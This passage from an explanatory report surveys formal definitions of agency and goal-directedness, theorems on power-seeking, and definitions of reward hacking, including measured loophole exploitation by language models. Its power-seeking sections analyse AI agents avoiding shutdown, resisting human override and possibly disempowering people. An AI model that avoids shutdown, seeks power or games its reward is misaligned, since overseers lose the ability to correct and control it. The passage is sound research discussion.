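Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a comparison of two explanations. We can describe a system as a device, by listing its response to each input, or as an agent, by naming a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If both explanations start with probability ½, Bayes' rule gives

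P(agent | behaviour) = G/(G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is its probability averaged over all the devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent's possible goals were the balloons, and a device was a table giving a response to each combination of the square ahead and the previous move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times as likely as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 900 times as likely as the device explanation. The agent explanation was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. Neither explanation fitted random movement well, but the device explanation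 was more likely, with a probability of 0.92.

An agent in this sense doesn't have to plan. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, just maps a board position to a move. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behavior. A thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call a "knife edge", because the device description "if it is cold, start heating" and the goal description "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

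Kenton and colleagues object that this comparison uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so we might mistake it for an agent whose goal is to stop the water.

### Would it act differently?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects on the world. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

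Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter then either moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left. In a structural causal model, the experimenter has changed the equation for a consequence of the choice, and the equation for the choice has changed in response.

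In a further experiment, the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat alone is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once the network is frozen after training, it generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different network in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

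They also used the test to correct an earlier safety analysis. Researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, and had concluded that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But developers usually train such models on users' past behaviour. If recommendations changed people's opinions in a different way, training would produce a different model, which would lead to different recommendations. Under the test, the system's influence on opinions is therefore goal-directed.

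Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies every decision, every goal and which agent each belongs to under five assumptions, including that agents choose the best available policy after every change. The theorem shows that the causal definition agrees with game theory about which systems are agents when those agents are ideally rational. It doesn't show that either definition fits the informal concept. The procedure can go wrong when its assumptions fail. For example, it treats a person and a robot assistant that share a goal as one agent.

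### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is goal-directed with a number. The number measures how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

To make predictions from a goal, we need to know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues allow every level of competence and, for each level, use the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system except its goal and its success rate. For a single choice d in a situation s, these policies have the form

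π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s]),

where U is the utility and the number β sets the competence. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best ones. The goal-directedness of an actual policy π is the largest value, over all β, of

E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of options and the average is over the choices that π makes.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes to the correct side 80% of the time. The best prediction gives probability 0.8 to the correct side. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the correct side gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

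The measure meets three requirements. It doesn't change if we double all the utilities or add a constant to them. It is zero for random behaviour and largest when the system always takes a uniquely best action. It is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect. Other measures could meet all three requirements, so this result is weaker than Shannon's uniqueness proof.

Some of its results seem odd at first. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score. In a grid experiment, the score of an optimal policy fell as the target area grew from one square to four, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence that someone was aiming at it.

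The score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. If goals can concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always describe its goal as doing exactly what it did. So the score would be useless for measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

### Two mice

We can compare the definitions on a small example. Two mice are tested separately, each for ten trials. In each trial, the mouse starts between two rooms and can smell which one contains cheese. The cheese is in the left room five times and the right room five times. One mouse is alive and learns from experience. The other is clockwork, much like a thermostat, with a sensor wired to its wheels so that it always rolls towards the smell. Both get the cheese all ten times.

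| | Live mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | higher score | lower score |
| Orseau and colleagues | agent with probability 0.77 or 0.5 | the same |
| Kenton and colleagues | agent | not an agent without its maker |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Orseau and colleagues' definition gives two figures because the probability of an agent depends on which devices we consider. Suppose a device has a separate response to each smell, and the reliability of each response is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Five identical responses to one smell then have an average probability of 1/6, so five to each of two smells have a probability of 1/36. An agent that wants cheese has only one unknown, its error rate, so ten successes have an average probability of 1/11. If we start with agent and device equally likely, the probability of an agent is (1/11)/(1/11 +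 1/36) = 0.77. But if the device is the single rule "go towards the smell", with one unknown error rate, it also gives 1/11, and the probability of an agent is 0.5.

An icy floor distinguishes the two mice if it makes each one slide into the room opposite the one it heads for. The live mouse will learn to head away from the smell, while the clockwork mouse will keep heading towards it and miss the cheese every time. Because it does not adapt, the clockwork mouse fails the test of Kenton and colleagues. It also has the lower universal intelligence, because the icy floor is one of many simple environments in which it does badly. On the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, it still scores 0.69 on the ice, now with missing the cheese as the goal.

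So the main disagreement is whether it matters what a system would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. MacDermott and colleagues accept that ignoring such circumstances is the main drawback of their measure, and suggest that applying it after interventions might help. They also found a weakness in Kenton and colleagues' test, which requires knowing which variables describe mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which describe single events. If we draw the model of the same mouse without the mechanism variables, the test finds no agent. As with Suzy, Billy and the bottle, the result can depend on which variables we choose.

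### Yes-or-no definitions and measures of degree

Lambda-definability and Turing-computability each pick out a class of functions, so we can ask whether the two classes have the same members. The definition by Kenton and colleagues also picks out a class. A measure of degree does so only if we choose a threshold, and any threshold for "agent" seems as arbitrary as one for "tall".

Measures of goal-directedness don't reliably rank systems in the same order. Celsius and Fahrenheit have at least this weaker kind of agreement, since they give different numbers but always rank temperatures the same way.

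Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures confuse goal-directedness with ability. They define it as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀)/(R_c − R₀),

where R is the system's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result possible with its abilities. A system that tries its hardest gets 1, however incompetent it is.

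Suppose a mouse named Ann has a poor nose but always follows it, and finds the cheese 70% of the time. Another mouse, Bob, has a perfect nose but gets distracted, and finds the cheese 80% of the time. Ann's GD is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = 1, and Bob's is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If we record only where the cheese was and where each mouse went, the maximum-entropy measure reverses the order, with 0.08 for Ann and 0.19 for Bob. If we also record what Ann smelled, her choices become perfectly predictable from her goal, her score rises to 0.69, and both measures rank her above Bob.

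### Tests on language models

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest of the four main tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it needed several to estimate the height reliably.

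To estimate R_c, they had each model separately find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If the real towers were shorter than the simulated ones, the model wasn't using its full ability. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, coming close enough to 1 on every task that the shortfall might have been chance. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. These models are now well out of date, so the method matters more than the scores. Its weak point is that it assumes a model's performance on the separate parts of a task shows what it could do on the whole. Keeping track of several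 subtasks at once may itself be an ability, and a model that lacks it would look unmotivated.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids towards a target square. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids per combination and ten attempts per grid. The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

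The next experiment added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When there was no door to unlock, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the target in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without the key.

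We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model valued the key or mistakenly thought it needed one. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small networks, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. The map is useful evidence because a wrong move that makes sense on it looks more like a mistaken belief than the lack of a goal. But researchers train probes on the right answers, so some of the map may come from the probes' training rather than from the model.

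### Agents that must contain a model of the world

Other researchers have proved that certain agents must have learned how their environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one". The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal with up to n steps. They proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

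√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and at most about 0.01 when n = 5,001.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when the agent pushes it. We can tell the agent to make the door open either at most 20 times in 50 pushes or more than 20 times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. We repeat this with numbers other than 20 to find where the agent switches goals, which tells us roughly how often the door opens.

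Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. The original theorem covers only environments the agent can observe fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments the agent can observe only partly.

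The result from Richens and colleagues connects a strong form of agency to something we can measure, but it doesn't define agency. A weather simulator contains a model of the world but pursues no goals, and a mouse can pursue cheese without being competent at every 50-step goal. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

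### An attempted squeeze

Could a squeezing argument fix the extension of "agent"? The attempt that follows is this report's own illustration.

A candidate sufficient condition for agency, S, is that a system responds nearly optimally, for some fixed goal, to every one of a wide range of changes in its environment. Few people would deny that such a system is an agent. A candidate necessary condition, N, is that at least one change in the consequences of the system's actions would lead it to act differently, once it had a chance to learn of the change. Every system that meets S also meets N. To show that the conditions are equivalent, we would need to prove that every system that meets N also meets S, which would mean that anything that adapts to one change adapts well to all the others.

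That is false. The live mouse can learn to head away from the smell, but it would never learn to choose the left room only on prime-numbered trials. We could weaken S or strengthen N, but then people would disagree about whether S is sufficient or N is necessary, as they would about whether a height between five foot eight and six foot three is tall.

A squeezing argument looks more promising for a sharper concept, that of an ideal general agent. The necessary condition could be that the system adapts nearly optimally to a wide range of changes, and the sufficient condition that it chooses its actions by working out their consequences from an accurate causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves part of what the argument needs, that any agent that adapts to enough changes must have learned such a model. It remains to be proved that the agent uses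 the model to choose its actions. A system that looked up the best action for every possible change in a gigantic table would adapt perfectly without working out any consequences. To exclude it, someone would have to prove that any system below a certain size that adapts this well must calculate its choices from a model. Even with that proof, the argument would apply only to ideal agents, which excludes mice, thermostats and probably people.

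### One concept or several?

Perhaps the definitions disagree because they define different things. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency, which involves autonomy, interaction with other agents, perception and initiative, from a stronger one that adds human attributes such as belief and obligation. They also wrote that the term had no single accepted definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes them in arguing that the word has since become too vague to describe AI systems usefully.

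The reply is that people agree about the core idea. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) holds that definitions of agents are not particularly controversial conceptually, and bases a deliberately weak definition on the features they share, including perception and goals. Some apparent disagreements are about where one system ends and another begins. Kenton and colleagues agree that the clockwork mouse and its maker, counted as one system, are an agent.

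But this doesn't resolve every case. Suppose a frozen network can carry out thousands of different instructions in a factory but can't learn anything new. For Richens and colleagues, it could be a clear example of a general agent. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the network itself isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if the machines began to respond differently. (A language model that reads about the change in its prompt and acts accordingly would pass.) Redrawing the boundary to include the training process means assessing a different system, and the factory's owner wants to know about the network.

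The case for several concepts is therefore stronger, at least for systems unlike people and animals, since people and animals usually have competence, persistence and the ability to adapt together. A safety argument has to specify which of these properties it depends on. If the worry is that a system will find another route to its goal when we block the first, showing that the goal predicted its behaviour well in training isn't enough, because a goal also predicts the clockwork mouse's behaviour well.

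## Power-seeking and reward hacking: what the theorems say about the informal claims

An agreed definition of an agent would not tell us what agents will do. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If the claim holds for AI systems and extends to power over people, it is a strong reason to fear those systems. Skeptics replied that people who make this claim are projecting human instincts onto machines.

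Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by defining power and proving when optimal behaviour seeks it.

### Power as average achievable value

They used the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them (perhaps with some randomness), and a reward for each state. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

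Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed and treat the reward function R as unknown, with some probability distribution over the possibilities. Let V*(s, γ) be the total that an optimal policy for R can expect from state s. The power of s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average E is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

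Suppose an agent has two moves. "Stop" leads to a state it can never leave. "Continue" leads to a corridor with three doors, each opening onto a room it can never leave. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Staying forever in a state with reward r is worth γr/(1 − γ) from the next step on, and the definition of power multiplies this by (1 − γ)/γ, which gives r. The power of the stopped state is therefore the average of one reward, 1/2. An agent in the corridor can pick the best room, so the corridor's power is the average of the largest of three rewards, 3/4.

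If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, it will head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent continues three times in four. (The match with the corridor's power is an accident of the rewards we chose. A different distribution would change the power but not the odds.)

The formula assigns a great deal of power to a person in a lottery shop, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Nobody would say that this person has the power to win, so Turner and colleagues also define a version that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about.

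### What the theorem states

Independent rewards from a single distribution are a strong assumption. The theorem avoids it by defining "most" through a count of the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among the states. For example, if the stopped state has reward 10 and the three rooms have rewards 5, 2 and 0, the agent stops. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. The stopped state gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. We can make the same kind of count for any starting reward function or any distribution over reward functions.

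The main theorem concerns policies that maximize average reward in the long run. We can describe such a policy's long-run behaviour by the share of time it spends in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run behaviours available from the same starting state, and suppose that:

- swapping some pairs of states turns D′ into part of D, so that D contains a copy of D′;
- the behaviours in D and D′ share no states with any other behaviour that is uniquely best for some reward function.

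Then, for every distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its shuffles make an optimal behaviour more likely to be in D than in D′ as make it more likely to be in D′ than in D. If D also contains a uniquely best behaviour with no counterpart in D′, the same statement with D and D′ swapped is false.

In the example, D is the three rooms and D′ is the stopped state. More generally, if the agent can't leave the shutdown state and could settle in other states instead, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

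Optimal policies don't always seek power, so this isn't true by definition. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but the second is optimal two times in three. The first move keeps more final states within reach, but it is a detour for most goals.

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, reach an apple or reach a cherry. If death has utility 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, the player chooses death. Swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes the player survive, so each setting that leads to death has two counterparts that don't.

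A procedure is n-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever a setting favours A, n different swaps each produce a setting that favours B, and no two of these swaps ever lead to the same setting. By the theorem, at least n times as many shuffled settings then favour B as favour A. The original theorem did not include this factor of n.

The result also applies to things that have no goals. A dial with six positions that kills Pac-Man at 1 and saves him at the other five meets the condition, and five times as many positions lead to survival as to death. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't meet the condition in the game Montezuma's Revenge, because it never learned to leave the first room and placing rewards elsewhere could not get it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget. They infer that sufficiently advanced training will,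 for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world, though they call part of this argument speculation.

### From shuffled rewards to real agents

Bostrom's claim is about what AI systems are likely to do. To derive it from the theorems, we also need to know which goals the systems will have, whether training gives them those goals, and whether keeping options open means taking power from people.

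We can infer what to expect from counting shuffles only if the shuffles are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that they may not be, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If we shuffle the rewards of a cleaning robot, we mostly get robots rewarded for things like leaving a puddle in the hall, and nobody would try to build those robots. Thorstad (2026) argues more generally in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do with shuffled values.

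Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how we divide the model into states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With 97 dream states and three rooms, an agent with independent rewards for each state would go to Dreamland 97 times in 100. If we accept this as a prediction, we should also accept that we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead expect a sensible agent to value all the dream states about equally, we are no longer counting states, and we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state. Like the choice of variables in definitions of actual causation, the choice of states needs a justification from outside the theorem.

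In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about an agent's goals and draws its desires at random from all possible desires. He finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. A bias here means only that the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing an option when there are n options. He finds no such bias towards survival or resources. In a later reply to critics, Gallow said that the assumption to challenge was his probability distribution over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead.

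Gallow also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the effort to him. Turner and colleagues' theorem partly allows for this, since whether a policy is optimal depends on everything that happens on the way to its final state. But the model has to include the drawbacks of pursuing something, and in the corridor example continuing has none.

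*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of distributions by arguing that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It concedes that this argument shows an incentive to avoid override but not how strong the incentive is, and so cannot predict what an agent will do.

Even if we knew the reward function, the trained agent might not pursue it, a doubt Turner himself later raised. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli cite his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argues that reward changes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become what the network tries to obtain. So a theorem about most reward functions may not apply to most trained agents.

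Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply that the same argument still applies after training. Suppose the agent faces a choice about shutdown that never came up in training. We can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to, without changing any reward it received in training, so its training is consistent with either goal. After the swap, the agent prefers to stay running because it can collect the reward repeatedly, whereas it visits the shutdown state only once. This is a better reason to shuffle rewards than ignorance, because it identifies the goals that training failed to rule out. But it doesn't show which of them training makes more likely. It also assumes that shutdown gives a reward only once, while in the original model a stopped agent collects its reward forever.

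The largest gap is that the theorems concern an agent's options, while the informal claims concern the disempowerment of people. No people appear in the corridor example, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. They only conjectured that such policies would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown differs from wanting to disempower humanity. An agent could, for example, want more options in order to save the whales. He also notes Gallow's argument that removing people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

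Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. We often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, since a fortune is better for some purposes and a seat in parliament for others. He thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. That seems right, because an option that lets an agent achieve almost anything beats the alternatives for almost any goal. If so, the theorems are most informative about the extreme case that worries people most, but they don't show that it will arise.

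### When a proxy is hackable

Power-seeking would matter less if designers could always give a system the reward they intended. Usually they give it a proxy. A boat in a racing game, for instance, learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

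J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

So a proxy is unhackable if an improvement by its standard never makes things worse by the true one.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

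The first of these results depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If the robot can choose by coin toss, the proxy and the true reward become hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy for the attic and bedroom, and its true value is also 0.5. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy, but its true value is 1. Switching from the
second robot to the first therefore raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

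Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Except in those two cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction contains both a policy before such a change and the policy after it. The result therefore also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

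With a finite set of policies, interesting unhackable pairs do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof is missing a condition, which is that the frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, one reward function can only agree with another, reverse it or be constant.

The impossibility result depends on a definition that is too strict as an account of reward hacking. Training on the proxy for the attic and bedroom would go past the robot that tosses a coin to one that always cleans both rooms, which is better for the owner than either of the robots we compared. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "strict, arguably too strict". They point out that it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even though nobody expects, for example, an agent learning to wash dishes to solve climate change.

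Still, the theorem means that if we write a reward for a narrow task and leave out everything else we value, we have no guarantee that more proxy reward never does harm. Such a guarantee requires restricting the policies or limiting the optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the definition canonical, applies it to just two policies, the best one for the repaired reward and a trusted reference policy, and proves that the rewards are unhackable on that set.

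### Proxies that stop correlating

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that would separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones and set a threshold for how badly an agent must do to count. An agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward does badly, but we wouldn't say it had hacked a proxy, because the negative was never a proxy for the true reward.

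The definitions of a proxy and of reward hacking both depend on a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars are meant to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive, which is the base policy here, higher average speed goes with shorter travel times. But cars trained on the proxy blocked the ramps onto the highway, which kept highway traffic fast and left the drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

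The definition led to a theorem about prevention. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. (The new policy must not go anywhere that the base policy never goes.) If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25. If χ² is 1, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

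This suggests a penalty on χ² during training. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a learned model of people's preferences, instead compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both in five environments. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | χ² penalty |
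|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic controls | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone gave a worse result than the base policy. The definition covers these clear cases, but the test was easy because three of the environments came from an earlier collection of reward-hacking examples. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each figure uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. In RLHF, the "true" reward was itself only a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues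 found that enough training could hack that too.

The definition's weak point is the choice of base policy. The circling boat, a standard example of reward hacking, meets the definition if the base policy is a competent human driver, but not if the base policy steers at random and covers even less of the course.

### Uses and predictions

Mathematicians valued Kolmogorov's axioms for what they could prove with them, and by that standard all three definitions have done fairly well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adopts Turner and colleagues' account as the formal statement of instrumental convergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends that definition to planning, where an agent's model of the world may rank two policies in the opposite order from how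 they rank in reality. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is a special case of the paper's general theory, and a relaxed version of the definition gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition by training against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward.

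The theorems have predicted much less. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a finding that language models tuned to maximize the reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This fits Turner and colleagues' theorem but only weakly supports it, because the theorem is about most reward functions and the finding covers only the ones those games happened to have. A direct test would shuffle the rewards in many different ways, train an agent on each version and count how many agents sought power.

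Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable, so their theorem can't predict which ones agents will hack. They report an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing the proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings, and the theorem doesn't distinguish those five from the other four. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats hacking as the expected result whenever an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and offers an index meant to predict which aspects will suffer. Laidlaw and colleagues have the clearest success so far. Their theorem implied that a penalty on visits would work better than the usual one, and it did in the four environments where the two differ.

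Researchers still lack much of the theory they need for language models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) argues that reward hacking has a formal definition but no theory of when and why it happens, and borrows one from criminology. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against adding together different behaviors called reward hacking, such as exploiting visible tests and tampering with the system that runs them. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version tuned by reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. We could apply Laidlaw and colleagues' definition here by taking DeepSeek-V3 as the base policy and asking whether R1-Zero does worse on the intended tasks. The exploit rates don't measure this, because a model can cheat more often and still solve more problems honestly.

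## Logical uncertainty, explanation and corrigibility: definitions built from lists of requirements

Researchers first defined power and reward hacking with formulas, and argued later about what the formulas captured. Other alignment researchers started, as Shannon did with entropy, by listing properties that the concept should have. Only one formula satisfied Shannon's list, but a list can also fail to single out a definition, because people disagree about what belongs on the list, no definition meets every requirement, or many different definitions do.

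### Prices for unproved statements

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer. If the digit is a 7, this follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so the probability that the digit is a 7 must also be 1. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability must be 0. Kolmogorov's axioms work well for uncertainty about dice, but not for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about conclusions that someone hasn't had time to reach.

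Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a method for handling logical uncertainty. For example, a computer should be able to run the method, and the method's probabilities should become logically consistent in the long run. If it has no way to predict a digit of π, it should give each possible value a probability of about 10%. It should also never be certain of something without a proof. Another property is that a good reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it, but Garrabrant and colleagues doubt whether this is clearly desirable.

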